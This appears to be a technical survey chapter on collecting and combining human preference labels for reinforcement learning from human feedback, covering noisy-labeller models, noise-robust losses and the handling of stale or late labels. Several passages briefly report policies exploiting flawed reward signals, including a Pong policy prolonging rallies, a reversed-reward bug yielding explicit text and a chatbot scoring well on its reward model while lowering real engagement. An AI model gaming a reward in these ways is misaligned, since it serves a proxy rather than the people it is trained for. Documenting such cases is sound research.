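The best plan was to buy only cheap labels with a small budget, a mix of cheap and expensive labels with a medium one, and only expensive labels with a large one. At a budget of 257, cheap labels made up 90% of the labels bought but only about half the spending.

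The boundaries depend on model size. Larger models needed fewer accurate labels, and ten were enough for GPT-4o-mini to reach 92% on a test of general knowledge. Mallen and Belrose were eliciting knowledge the models already had. A model can't have learned in advance what a particular group of users will like, so preference training may need more labels than these figures suggest.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

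A majority vote gives the best and worst workers an equal say. In the 1970s, the statisticians Dawid and Skene developed a way to estimate each worker's accuracy and the right answers together. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, explain it in a tutorial. In outline:

1. Take the majority vote on each item as a provisional answer.
2. Score each worker against the provisional answers.
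3. Recalculate how likely each answer is to be right, giving more weight to workers with higher scores.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates settle.

In the simplest version, each worker has a single accuracy, $p$, and each vote has a weight of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A worker who guesses at random has $p = 0.5$, so their votes have zero weight. The full version records a separate accuracy for each correct answer, so it can detect a worker who always clicks on the left, because their accuracy is 100% when the left output is better and 0% when the right output is better.

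Suppose three workers, Ana, Ben and Cara, label the same large set of pairs:

| Worker | True accuracy | Agreement with the majority | Correct weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 85% | 2.20 |
| Ben | 70% | 81% | 0.85 |
| Cara | 60% | 73% | 0.41 |

Their majority vote is right 83.4% of the time, which is worse than using Ana's answers alone. The first scores, in the third column, make the workers look too similar because each person's own vote helps to form the majority. Repeating the steps gradually separates the scores. By the sixth pass, Ana's vote outweighs the other two combined, which is correct because she is still right 72% of the time when Ben and Cara both disagree with her. The estimates keep moving towards the true accuracies after that.

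This can work without an answer key because accurate workers agree with other people more often. Define each worker's edge over guessing as $e = 2p - 1$, which is 0.8 for Ana, 0.4 for Ben and 0.2 for Cara. Two workers with independent errors agree with probability $(1 + e_1e_2)/2$. Ana and Ben therefore agree on 66% of pairs, Ana and Cara on 58%, and Ben and Cara on 54%. A developer can see those three rates, turn them back into the products 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08, and solve for Ana's edge:

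$$e_{\text{Ana}}^2 = \frac{0.32 \times 0.16}{0.08} = 0.64$$

The edge is 0.8, so the accuracy is 90%.

This method requires workers to label many of the same pairs. With 100 shared pairs, the margin of error on an agreement rate is about 10 percentage points, so Ben and Cara's 54% couldn't be distinguished from the 50% expected from guessing. The agreement rates would also be identical if all three edges were the same size but negative, so the developer has to assume that most workers do better than chance.

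The worst failures come from shared mistakes. Suppose Ben and Cara both copy a chatbot that is right 70% of the time, so they agree on every pair, and Ana agrees with each of them 66% of the time. The same calculation then estimates Ben and Cara's accuracy at 100% and Ana's at 66%, which gives Ana the least influence even though she is the best worker.

The Dawid-Skene method fails when each item has only one label, because that label is automatically the majority and every worker appears to make no errors. Khetan and colleagues instead compare each worker with a model. They train the model on the raw labels, measure how often each worker agrees with its predictions, and retrain it with less weight on the workers who agree least. Each worker still has to label enough items for the method to detect guessing.

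### Reliability in comparisons

The Dawid-Skene method treats every pair as a separate question. Crowd-BT, which Chen and colleagues published in 2013, adds worker reliability to the Bradley-Terry model. If the scores say that output A should win with probability $P$, a worker with reliability $\alpha$ picks A with probability

$$\alpha P + (1-\alpha)(1-P)$$

A reliability of 1 means the worker's choices follow the scores, 0.5 means the worker is guessing, and 0 means the worker consistently reverses the answers. The method alternates between fitting the scores and fitting each worker's reliability. It can compare two workers who never label the same pair, because it measures both against the same scores.

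Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, point out that Crowd-BT needs gold questions for its first estimates of reliability, and they present a method that doesn't. It multiplies the score difference by a number $\beta$ for each worker, which ranges from 1 for an ideal worker to −1 for someone who reverses every preference. A worker who guesses has a $\beta$ of 0.

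The two formulas describe different kinds of unreliable worker. When the scores differ by 1, a worker with an $\alpha$ of 0.8 picks the better output 64% of the time, and a worker with a $\beta$ of 0.5 does so 62% of the time. When the scores differ by 6, the first is right 80% of the time and the second 95%. Crowd-BT therefore suits a careless worker, who makes mistakes even on obvious pairs, while $\beta$ suits one who can't see small differences. Shejole and colleagues report that their method beat several others on real and synthetic data, with the largest gains when there were many spammers.

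Both methods score a fixed list of items, but a policy keeps producing new outputs. *Batch Reinforcement Learning from Crowds* (Zhang and Kashima, 2021) replaces the list with a reward model. Its method, Deep Crowd-BT, estimates the reliability of each label separately, using the worker's identity, other people's answers to the same pair and the reward model's prediction.

The test of Deep Crowd-BT used recordings of four Atari games and 2,500 simulated workers, who were right 70% of the time on average and labelled at most 20 pairs each. Deep Crowd-BT produced the best final policies on Seaquest and Enduro. On Breakout and BeamRider, majority voting finished close behind but learned more slowly. Treating every label as correct worked about as well in the end on BeamRider, and the plain Crowd-BT formula did slightly better than the full method on Breakout.

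### Weighted votes during training

Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, combined votes while a simulated robot was learning. They used the Spectral Meta-Learner, a method that needs no gold questions and has no settings to adjust:

1. Everyone labels every pair, with +1 for the first clip and −1 for the second.
2. A table records how strongly each two people's answers vary together.
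3. The table's leading eigenvector gives each person a weight. These are the weights whose products come closest to reproducing the table.
4. For each pair, the method adds up the weighted answers, and the sign of the total is the label.

It rests on the same idea as the three-worker example, that the pattern of agreement reveals who is accurate.

Chhan and colleagues simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 members, 100 of each size. The members' error rates were mostly between 15% and 40%. The weighted vote was more accurate than a majority vote in about 90% of the crowds, usually by less than four percentage points. It was also more accurate than the best individual in nearly all the crowds.

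They then trained policies on three tasks with two crowds of 15. With one crowd, the weighted vote was about four points more accurate than the majority vote and produced better policies on all three tasks. With the other, the two kinds of vote were about equally accurate, and the weighted vote made little difference. Small gains in accuracy may build up because the method collects new labels throughout training, but two hand-picked crowds are weak evidence.

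The bigger drawback is that every pair needs 15 answers. Chhan and colleagues didn't test whether collecting one answer on each of 15 different pairs would have trained a better policy.

### Losses that expect mistakes

A developer who knows nothing about individual workers can still allow for errors in the loss. Christiano and colleagues assumed that every answer had a 10% chance of being random. Half of those random answers would be right by luck, so if the reward model gives A a probability $P$ of winning, the predicted chance that a person picks A is

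$$0.05 + 0.9P$$

This is the Crowd-BT formula with a reliability of 0.95 for every labeler. The predicted probability of a label never falls below 5%, so a single label adds at most $-\ln 0.05$, or about 3.0, to the loss, which would have no upper limit without the adjustment.

The adjustment matters most when a label contradicts a confident reward model. Here the label picks the output that the model scores lower:

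| Score difference | Ordinary loss | Adjusted loss | Ordinary push | Adjusted push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.31 | 1.23 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 3.05 | 2.38 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 6.00 | 2.95 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The push is how strongly a label moves the score difference. A misclick on the most obvious pair produces the largest push under the ordinary loss but almost none under the adjusted loss.

The disadvantage is that a correct label also has almost no effect when the reward model is confidently wrong, so a model that becomes confident in a mistake early in training will be slow to correct it.

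### Why the kind of error matters

Random errors are fairly harmless if there are enough labels. Suppose 40% of answers are random clicks, so 20% of labels are wrong. An output that would have won 88% of its comparisons with another now wins 73%, which still ranks it first. But the score difference that a reward model learns between the two falls from 2 to about 1. Larger differences shrink more, so a difference of 4 falls to about 1.3. The penalty for drifting from the original model then counts for more relative to the reward, so the policy changes less unless the developer lowers the penalty.

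Labeling errors that favor a feature of the output, such as length, can make the worse answer win. Suppose answer A is better by 1 point and would normally win 73% of the time, but answer B is longer. If 40% of the labels are random clicks, A still wins 64% of the time. If that 40% instead always favors the longer answer, A wins only 44% of the time. The reward model then learns to score B above A, and collecting more labels makes this wrong ranking more certain.

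Assuming a fixed rate of random answers won't correct for workers who react to an irrelevant feature, such as an item's position on the screen. FactorBT, which Shejole and colleagues describe, assumes that workers sometimes judge quality and sometimes react to such a feature, and it estimates how strongly each worker reacts. But the developer has to know which features to include and be sure they are irrelevant. Length, for example, can be relevant, because some people prefer a longer answer when it is more complete.

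### Allowing for errors without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference labels without fitting a separate reward model. In the notation used earlier, DPO scores a text by $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$, which measures how much more likely training has made it. DPO applies the same loss as before to this score, so a wrong label changes the policy directly.

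Several variants make DPO more tolerant of errors. One, rDPO, corrects the loss for a known share of flipped labels, $\varepsilon$. Its correction follows a standard formula for noisy labels:

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)L_{\text{label}} - \varepsilon L_{\text{reversed}}}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Here $L_{\text{label}}$ is the loss for the recorded choice and $L_{\text{reversed}}$ is the loss for the opposite one. If 20% of labels are wrong, the two losses have weights of 1.33 and −0.33. If 45% are wrong, the weights are 5.5 and −4.5, so small random variations in the data have large effects. Khetan and colleagues criticise this kind of correction for becoming unstable when workers are close to guessing. The correction also depends on the true error rate, which developers rarely know.

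ROPO instead reduces the weight of very uncertain examples or drops them. Hölder-DPO uses a loss in which the most extreme outliers have no influence, much as in the last row of the table above.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate the chance that each label is correct, using both the worker's record and the policy's current prediction:

$$w = \frac{\eta P}{\eta P + (1-\eta)(1-P)}$$

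Here $\eta$ is the worker's estimated reliability and $P$ is the probability the policy gives to the labelled choice. Suppose a worker is right 80% of the time. If the policy gives the worker's choice a probability of 88%, the label is 97% likely to be correct. If that probability is 12%, the label is 35% likely to be correct, and it changes the policy about a quarter as much as it would in ordinary DPO. The worker's new reliability is the average of $w$ over all their labels.

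RE-PO generally improved four training methods on two language models. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of chatbot answers, it raised win rates by up to seven percentage points. Cao and colleagues also report gains with MultiPref's human labels. Their proof that the method recovers workers' true reliability assumes that the policy's predictions are already perfectly calibrated. In practice, if the policy consistently favors a bad kind of answer, the method can lower its reliability estimates for workers who reject those answers.

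Cao and colleagues cite an estimate that 20–40% of pairs in modern preference datasets have corrupted or inconsistent labels. Some of those labels probably reflect differences in values or taste rather than errors.

### Discounting or inverting a labeller

A worker who always picks the worse clip, perhaps after misreading the instructions, is as informative as one who is always right, once the developer knows to reverse the answers. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) learns a trust value for each worker together with the reward model. The value can be positive, near zero or negative, and a negative value reverses that worker's labels.

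Flipping the sign of every score and every trust value leaves the predictions unchanged, but it would train the policy to do the opposite of what people want. To avoid this, Hosseini and colleagues start with equal trust in every labeller and a reward model that gives every clip the same score, so the first updates follow the majority. In 200 tests with three reliable labellers and one who reversed every preference, this starting point always led to the right sign, while large random starting scores did so only 36% of the time. With one reliable labeller and three who reversed every preference, the method got the sign wrong every time.

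They also trained simulated robots on labels from three reliable labellers and one whose labels were reversed. The robot swept an object into a hole in about 85% of attempts, compared with 100% after training on the true reward. It succeeded about half as often with a method that filters out suspicious labels, and almost never when all labellers were treated equally. In another task, a reversed labeller was usually more useful than a random one when labels were scarce. All these labellers were simulated, and real workers are unlikely to be so consistently wrong.

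Inverting labels is dangerous when people disagree because they want different things. Chhan and colleagues simulated 11 people who wanted a robot to run forwards and four who wanted it to jump high. Early in training, the four had negative weights and the others had positive ones, and Chhan and colleagues used this difference to identify the minority. A method that treats a negative weight as a sign of reversed labels would invert the four people's labels and train the robot against their wishes. Hosseini and colleagues give a similar warning about legitimate minority views.

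### Choosing which pairs to ask about

Developers can also get more from a budget by choosing which pairs people label. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different random samples of the labels, generated ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and asked people to label the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most.

If the three models disagree, giving clip A a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of winning, at least two of them must be badly wrong, and a label will help to show which. If they all agree on 50%, they may have correctly learned that the clips are equally good.

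In some tasks, choosing pairs this way made the policy worse than choosing them at random. Christiano and colleagues used scripted labels for that test, so human error can't be the reason. They call their measure of uncertainty crude and suggest choosing pairs by how much a label is expected to improve the result. One possible explanation is that the models' predictions differ most on strange clips, which are of little use for learning about ordinary behaviour.

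*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) recommends choosing pairs with a small predicted difference in score and buying more labels in early rounds. But those experiments also used synthetic labels and assumed that every pair costs the same to label. A script that always picks the higher-scoring output labels even the closest pair correctly. If people are right only 55% of the time on close pairs, each of their labels carries about a sixteenth as much information about which output is better as a label that is right 70% of the time. Many such labels together would still show that the outputs are close, which is useful for a reward model.

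Metcalf and colleagues found that keeping only the easy pairs, those with the most agreement, doesn't solve the problem either. As a compromise, *Clean or Annotate* (2021) proposes looking for labels that seem wrong and paying for a second opinion only on those.

*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) describes a system that estimated its labellers' reliability while choosing which questions to put to them. The labellers judged whether an action was right or wrong when the system was most uncertain about the best choice. The system learned faster in most tasks, including simulated control of blood sugar. The labellers were again simulated, and the system also received an ordinary reward.

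Choosing questions this way can slow training down. Mallen and Belrose tried buying accurate labels only for the examples their model was least sure about after training on cheap ones. The accurate labeling could not start until this first stage of training had finished, and the second stage had to wait for it. At a budget of 257, accuracy was 79% instead of 77%, a difference that could be chance, and at larger budgets there was no gain.

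## How does a training loop use labels that arrive late and unevenly?

A training loop usually keeps running while people label. It stores each label with the outputs being compared and regularly refits the reward model to all the stored labels, so a late label counts as much as one that arrives on time. Staleness, or how much the policy has changed since it produced those outputs, is harder to deal with because the main remedy is to buy newer labels. Several large language-model projects collect labels in batches a week or more apart, which makes the labels staler but much easier to check.

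### Three processes that run side by side

Christiano and colleagues ran the training loop as three simultaneous processes. One trained the policy on the reward model's current scores (acting), one collected people's choices between clips (comparing), and one trained the reward model on those choices (fitting).

The policy produced clips for workers to compare, a fitting process used their answers to update the reward model, and the policy then trained on the updated model's scores. None of these steps needed an immediate response from the next. If no answers came in for an hour, the policy kept training on scores from the reward model it already had.

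An Atari run took about a day to cover 50 million timesteps, or roughly 2.1 million an hour. Suppose a contractor opens a pair of clips 10 million timesteps into the run, goes to lunch and answers an hour later:

| Timesteps so far | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10.0 million | The comparing process sends out the pair. |
| 10.0 to 12.1 million | A few hundred other answers arrive. The reward model trains on them, and the policy trains on the changing scores. |
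| 12.1 million | The late answer arrives, and the comparing process stores it with its two clips. |
| 30,000 timesteps later | The fitting process has gone through all its labels once, including the late one. |

The last step takes less than a minute, so nearly all of the delay is human. The policy never stops.

### Late labels and stale labels

The order in which labels arrive has little effect on a reward model that is refitted to all of them. The model's loss is a sum over labels, and that sum is the same in any order.

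If a system discards old labels, the order in which labels arrive affects which ones it trains on. In their Atari runs, Christiano and colleagues kept only the last 3,000 labels so that new ones had enough influence. By the end of a run with 5,500 labels, they had discarded the first 2,500. A late answer to an old pair would have counted as a new label and been kept as long as any other.

A stale label is still correct. If one clip shows a robot landing on its feet and another shows it landing on its head, the first is still better after the robot has learned to run. But the reward model now has to score clips of running, and the label is little help in choosing between two ways of running.

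Meta has published unusually clear figures on how quickly this happens. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 successive versions of a chatbot that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators picked the more engaging of two replies, and the researchers refitted the reward model each time a new batch of labels came in. The table shows how often each reward model predicted the annotators' choices in existing conversations, where guessing would score 50%:

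| Reward model trained on labels up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September model lost most of its advantage over guessing within a month, then got no worse. Refitting to all the labels corrected the decline each time without lowering accuracy on the older batches. When annotators chatted with the characters themselves, the September model's accuracy fell from 60.8% to about 50% on the newer conversations, which is no better than guessing.

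The policy changed between batches, but so did the prompts, which came from recent conversations, and the pool of models that wrote the replies. These figures therefore overstate the effect of the policy's own progress. Nie and colleagues kept the annotation guidelines nearly constant, and they credit this for how well the old and new labels worked together.

### More labels early, fewer later

A reward model needs many labels at the start, when it has learned nothing, and some throughout, because the policy keeps reaching new situations. Christiano and colleagues balanced the two with a falling label rate. For the robots, they collected a quarter of the labels from a policy acting at random, and then asked for labels at a rate proportional to

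$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{T + 2{,}000{,}000}$$

where $T$ is the number of timesteps so far. The rate halves by 2 million timesteps and falls to a quarter by 6 million. For Atari, they collected 500 labels first and used 5 million in place of 2 million. Half of the remaining 5,000 labels then fall in roughly the first 12 million of the 50 million timesteps. They also trained the Atari reward model on the first 500 labels before the policy began learning, in case the policy picked up bad habits from an untrained reward model and never lost them.

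Frequent updates cause another problem because each one can shift or stretch the reward model's scores. If an update doubled every score, the policy would be trained on rewards twice as large even though nobody's preferences had changed. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the scores to have a mean of zero and a fixed spread. Ziegler and colleagues did the same for text, measuring the mean and spread on the original language model's outputs. Their rescaling also kept the penalty for drifting from the original model at a steady strength relative to the reward.

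To test whether later labels helped, Christiano and colleagues trained some policies with labels gathered only at the beginning. These policies performed poorly. On Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and kept up the same rally indefinitely. A policy that moves at random loses most of its points, so the early clips probably contained many examples of losing and few of winning. A script supplied the labels in this test, so human error can't explain the results.

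### When people don't keep to the schedule

With human labellers, the falling rate was only approximate. Contractors signed up for time slots in a spreadsheet and could start up to 10 minutes early or late for the robot tasks, or up to 30 minutes for Atari. Sometimes the server ran out of clips, and contractors were instructed to wait a minute and refresh the page. One contractor on Hopper, the one-legged robot, did not follow the usual schedule, which made the policy's progress visibly irregular.

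On Atari, the researchers suspected that uneven labelling had concentrated the labels in narrow parts of the game. Each game needed about five hours of labelling, spread over a day of training. If a contractor did all of it in one sitting, the labels would cover only about a fifth of the run. The reward model would have no labels from the other four-fifths, and refitting it could not make up for that.

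### Making the policy wait

Ziegler and colleagues dealt with this by tying the policy's progress to the number of labels received. Before each practice text (an episode), the system calculated how many labels it should have by then:

$$l(n) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N_\pi}\right)^2\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of episodes so far, $N_\pi$ is the planned total of 2 million, $N_0$ is the number of labels collected before training and $N$ is the final number of labels. With assumed values of 10,000 for $N_0$ and 60,000 for $N$, the schedule looks like this:

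| Share of training completed | Labels due | New labels since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | – |
| 25% | 31,875 | 21,875 |
| 50% | 47,500 | 15,625 |
| 75% | 56,875 | 9,375 |
| 100% | 60,000 | 3,125 |

If the system had fewer labels than the schedule required, training paused until enough arrived, so slow labeling left computers idle.

To make pauses rare, the system aimed to keep at least 1,000 questions open at all times. It sent the labellers another batch whenever the total number of questions sent was below $l(n) + 1{,}000$.

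That queue makes the labels staler. Suppose people answer the questions in order and only just keep up with the schedule. A new question then waits until 1,000 more labels are due. In the example above, that wait grows from about 1% of the run at the start to 2% at the midpoint and 4% three-quarters of the way through, because labels fall due more and more slowly. A shorter queue would keep the labels fresher but leave the system more exposed to periods when people label slowly.

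The system trained the reward model once before the policy started, then refitted it 19 times, each time after the same number of new labels. Most labels come early, so most refits do too; in the example, about three-quarters fall in the first half of the run. Each refit started again from the original language model with a new final layer and made one pass through all the labels so far, treating late labels the same as the rest.

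Some labels arrived at a constant rate regardless of the schedule. They came from progress checks, in which people chose among two texts from the original model and two from the current policy. The researchers also added these labels to the training data, which gave the reward model a small but steady supply of recent comparisons.

### Did fresher labels help?

Ziegler and colleagues also trained policies offline, using the same number of labels but collecting them all from the original model before training. They then had people compare the two kinds of policy:

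| Task | Labels for each policy | Online policy preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Happy continuations | 5,000 | 50% |
| Descriptive continuations | 5,000 | 52% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% |
| Summaries of news articles | 60,000 | 65% |

(The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit, without explaining the difference from the 64% in the results.)

Online collection made no clear difference on the style tasks. The researchers suggest that this is because those tasks need so little data. A language model can already distinguish happy text from sad text after a few examples, and its classifications probably stay accurate as the policy changes. For summaries, online collection seemed to help, and the offline policy's summaries were often inaccurate.

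The 64% and 65% results for summaries are less certain than they look, because training runs vary and the researchers couldn't afford to repeat them with human labels. In the same set of comparisons, the Reddit policy trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time. Doubling the labels is unlikely to have made the policy worse, so differences of this size can arise by chance. On ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary, the online policy led by about 3 points on news and had almost no lead on Reddit. The researchers warn that even the 3-point lead could be largely noise.

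Christiano and colleagues' scripted tests, which they repeated several times, are better evidence that labels from the start of training aren't enough. They also suggest that later labels matter most when the policy ends up far from where it began. A Pong policy that starts with random play changes a lot as it becomes good, whereas a drift penalty kept Ziegler and colleagues' policies close to the original model.

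### Why the researchers gave up on continuous labelling

Although online collection gave their best summaries, Ziegler and colleagues decided not to use it again, partly because some workers labelled badly. The labelling company estimated each person's accuracy from gold questions, and collecting enough answers to them takes time. If one question in ten is gold and the company needs 20 gold answers to be confident, a careless worker will have supplied 180 real labels by then. In an online system, the reward model may already have trained on those labels.

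Deleting those labels afterwards only partly repairs the damage. Refitting the reward model from scratch removes their effect on it, but the policy has already trained on the old model's scores, and people have since spent time comparing that policy's outputs. The researchers also say that the difficulty of checking quality online kept them from noticing that labellers were rewarding copied sentences.

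The software was also a problem because labelling, reward-model training and policy training all depended on each other, so a bug in any of them broke the whole run. To investigate a bug, the researchers often had to switch to offline training, fix it there and switch back.

The overnight bug mentioned earlier, which reversed the reward and produced sexually explicit text, shows how badly this can go. The text stayed fluent because the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty for drifting from natural language, so the two reversals cancelled and the penalty still worked. Reversing the reward alone would have rewarded drift and usually produced gibberish. More labels couldn't help, because the better the reward model learned what people disliked, the more accurately the policy produced it. Collecting labels in batches wouldn't have prevented the bug, but labellers wouldn't have been judging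 the policy's outputs while it trained.

For future work, the researchers planned to collect a batch of labels, fit the reward model, freeze it, train the policy, and collect the next batch of labels on the new policy's outputs. This allows days for checking each batch and lets researchers work on one stage without running the others. They cite earlier research on dialogue systems in which batched and online training performed about equally well in simulation.

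### Labelling in rounds

The follow-up project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained each new reward model on all the labels collected so far. Its four successive training sets contained about 10,800, 41,900, 47,100 and 64,700 comparisons. The researchers had no fixed plan for which policies to sample from and chose whatever seemed best at the time.

The labellers' standards might have changed over a longer period of work. To check this, the researchers included comparisons between summaries from a fixed early model and summaries written by people in most batches. A change in each side's share of wins would probably have meant that the labellers' standards had changed, but the shares stayed about the same. Comparisons may be steadier than scores because each includes its own reference point. When Ziegler and colleagues had asked for scores from 1 to 10, the scores drifted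 during training as people got used to better text.

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic collected 22,000 comparisons in roughly weekly rounds over about five weeks. The paper calls this "online" training, but in each round the researchers mixed the new labels with the old ones and trained new reward models and policies. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's answers more alike, so they kept the comparisons varied by having workers interact with several policies from different stages during the same period.

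The researchers then tested whether the fresher labels had helped. They trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons from the project's first model, and another on the same number split equally between that model, an improved version that picked the best of several answers, and the policies from the weekly rounds. Crowd workers clearly preferred the second policy. The settings and the amount of data were the same, so neither explains the preference. But a third of the second policy's data came from the best-of-several version, so it's hard to say how much the weekly rounds contributed. The researchers also think their workers probably improved over the project.

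Fresh labels can be harder to give. The final reward model in Anthropic's project predicted workers' choices 74% of the time for the first model's answers, 70% for the best-of-several answers and 67% for those from the weekly rounds. Meta saw the same thing on a larger scale, with over a million comparisons collected in 14 weekly batches (*Llama 2*, 2023). As the chatbot improved, the share of pairs that annotators marked as nearly equal or were unsure about rose sharply. People disagree more about such pairs, as described earlier, which is an argument for including some older models in each batch.

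Weekly updates have remained in use. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that each week Meta refreshed the pool of models that supplied the answers for its preference labels on images and text.

### How far to train between batches

Once the reward model is frozen, the policy moves further from the labelled outputs with every update, so developers have to decide when to stop training it. Nie and colleagues learned this from the failure of version 12 of their chatbot. Their reward model scored it higher than its predecessor on 70.7% of user prompts, well above the usual 50–65%. But a second measure, based on internal conversations, put it behind at 43.7%. In a seven-day test with real users, engagement among people who used the characters, measured by time and activity, fell by 2.9%.

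After that, the researchers treated a win rate above 65% as a warning and aimed for about 60%. They now also treat a wide gap between the two measures as a warning. The later versions improved again, but several other things had changed, including the annotation guidelines.

Using recent prompts also helped. Nie and colleagues trained two copies of the same chatbot, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and one on prompts from earlier versions. The copy trained on recent prompts did 10.6% better on the same measure of use. The experiment varied the prompts used in reinforcement learning, not the preference labels, but both go out of date for the same reason.

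### What if labels came back instantly?

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, tested how much could be gained if human delay didn't exist. Their simulated labeller was a reward model that Google DeepMind had trained on real human choices, and it answered at once. They compared several ways of training a 9-billion-parameter language model:

- Offline training collected every label from the original model.
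- Periodic training made a new policy after every 25,600 labels.
- Online training updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels.
- A fourth version added a measure of the reward model's uncertainty to online training and used it to choose which answers to compare.

The fourth version needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training on 200,000. Fresh labels, the choice of questions and some changes to the learning algorithm all contributed to this tenfold reduction. One of those changes added a small constant to each reinforcement signal. Without it, online training improved for a while and then collapsed. The researchers also report that periodic training works better with shorter rounds, but each round requires training new models from scratch.

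A team using real people would find it harder to achieve the saving. Twenty thousand labels in groups of 64 means about 310 updates, and each has to wait for the slowest answer in its group. If each wait lasts ten minutes, the total is 52 hours. The system could go ahead without the slowest answers and add them later, but Asghari and colleagues' labeller was never late, so we can't tell from the experiment how much that would harm training.

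The advantage of newer labels has a theoretical basis. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) explains that offline training is limited by its dataset's coverage. If the labelled pairs lack good answers, collecting more pairs of the same kind won't necessarily supply them.

### Correcting old experience

New labels can also improve what the policy learns from its past behaviour. Christiano and colleagues used learning algorithms that discard each stretch of behaviour soon after training on it. Other algorithms keep all past behaviour in a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly, so they need far less new experience. But each stored step keeps the reward that the reward model gave it at the time, which can become outdated as new labels change the model.

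Suppose a robot lunges forward and the reward model gives the lunge a reward of 0.8. Later labels show that people dislike lunging, and the refitted reward model would give it 0.1. If the buffer still holds the old reward of 0.8, the policy will keep learning to lunge.

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) rescores the whole buffer of past experience every time the reward model changes. The human labels stay as they are, and only the computed rewards change. This takes some computing but no extra labelling, and a label that arrives late can still correct the rewards for experience collected long before it.

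One experiment used a four-legged walking robot, with 1,400 scripted labels and ten runs per method. Rescoring improved the result significantly. Letting the robot explore before any labelling improved it further, because the labeller then had more varied clips to compare. With both changes, the policy performed as well as one trained on the true reward.

In a demonstration with human labels, the same system learned a backflip from 50 comparisons, whereas Christiano and colleagues had used 900. This difference wasn't measured in a controlled experiment, and in both cases the researchers did the labelling themselves. Even so, getting more use out of each label helps when labels arrive slowly, because training needs fewer of them.

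### Delays in the computing

Recent research on "asynchronous" training of language models mostly addresses delays in generating text, rather than in collecting human labels. The reward often comes from a program or a fixed reward model, so training doesn't have to wait for a person. But some answers are much longer than others, and if training waits for the longest one in each batch, expensive processors sit idle.

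The solution is to let generation and training run separately. As Lambert describes, the trainer fills each batch with whichever answers finished most recently. By then, the policy may have gone through several updates since it started writing them. *DORA* (2026) defines staleness as the number of updates between the version that wrote an answer and the version now training on it, and sets an upper limit:

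$$v(\text{training}) - v(\text{writing}) \le K$$

With $K = 0$, every answer comes from the current version, so the processors have to wait. A larger $K$ reduces the waiting but makes the answers older. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) describes the same trade-off.

The trainer can correct for the difference between versions by multiplying each answer's influence by an importance weight. This weight is the probability that the current version would write the answer, divided by the probability under the version that wrote it. If an answer's probability has risen from 2% to 3%, it counts one and a half times. Small changes in the probability of each token multiply over a long answer, so if each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, the weight for the whole answer is about 21,000.

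Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that such extreme weights let a few answers dominate each update. A standard way to measure the damage is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2}$$

If 63 answers have a weight of 1 and another has a weight of 50, the 64 answers are worth only about five equally weighted ones. Huang and colleagues take smaller training steps when this number is low. Their method stayed stable with answers up to 128 steps old, and on a long tool-use task it matched ordinary training while taking 40% as long. Another approach is to ignore tokens whose weights fall outside a set range. *Part II* (2025), a paper on the ROLL Flash training system, lists this among the main corrections.

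These methods don't solve the problem of slow human labels. An importance weight corrects for how often the policy would now write an answer, but it can't supply a person's opinion of an answer that nobody has labelled. Labels can also arrive too late to use. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* reports a training run that reached its best result in 2 hours and 54 minutes, so a week-long round of labelling would have ended long after the run did. Nie and colleagues' project used both asynchronous computing and human labels, but asynchronous computing only makes better use of the time between batches.

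### Offline, batched and online collection

| | Staleness | Idle time | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Grows throughout training | Labelling has to finish before training starts, but nothing waits after that | Easiest, since developers can check every label first and reuse the same set to compare methods |
| Batched | Grows during each round and falls when the next batch arrives | The policy waits for each batch, and labellers wait for each new policy, unless the developer has other work for them | Easy, since developers can check each batch before training on it |
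| Online | Lowest, though labels still wait in the queue and for the next refit | Either the policy pauses for slow labellers, or labellers stand by for new outputs | Hardest, since labels can affect the policy before checks are complete |

Offline collection is reasonable when the policy won't move far from its starting point, as in the style tasks. Online collection suits quick judgements of a policy that is changing fast, as when a robot is learning to walk, especially if the developer already trusts the labellers. For most language-model work, batches are better, because reading takes minutes, checking takes days and the policy can be retrained between batches.

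Developers can also decide when to collect a new batch of labels by testing the current reward model on fresh comparisons. A few hundred are enough. If the model predicts them about as well as it predicted the last batch, the existing labels are adequate for now. If its accuracy has dropped from 72% to 57%, as happened at Meta, further training against it is likely to be wasted.

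## Can a learner be built so that late or wrong labels do little harm?

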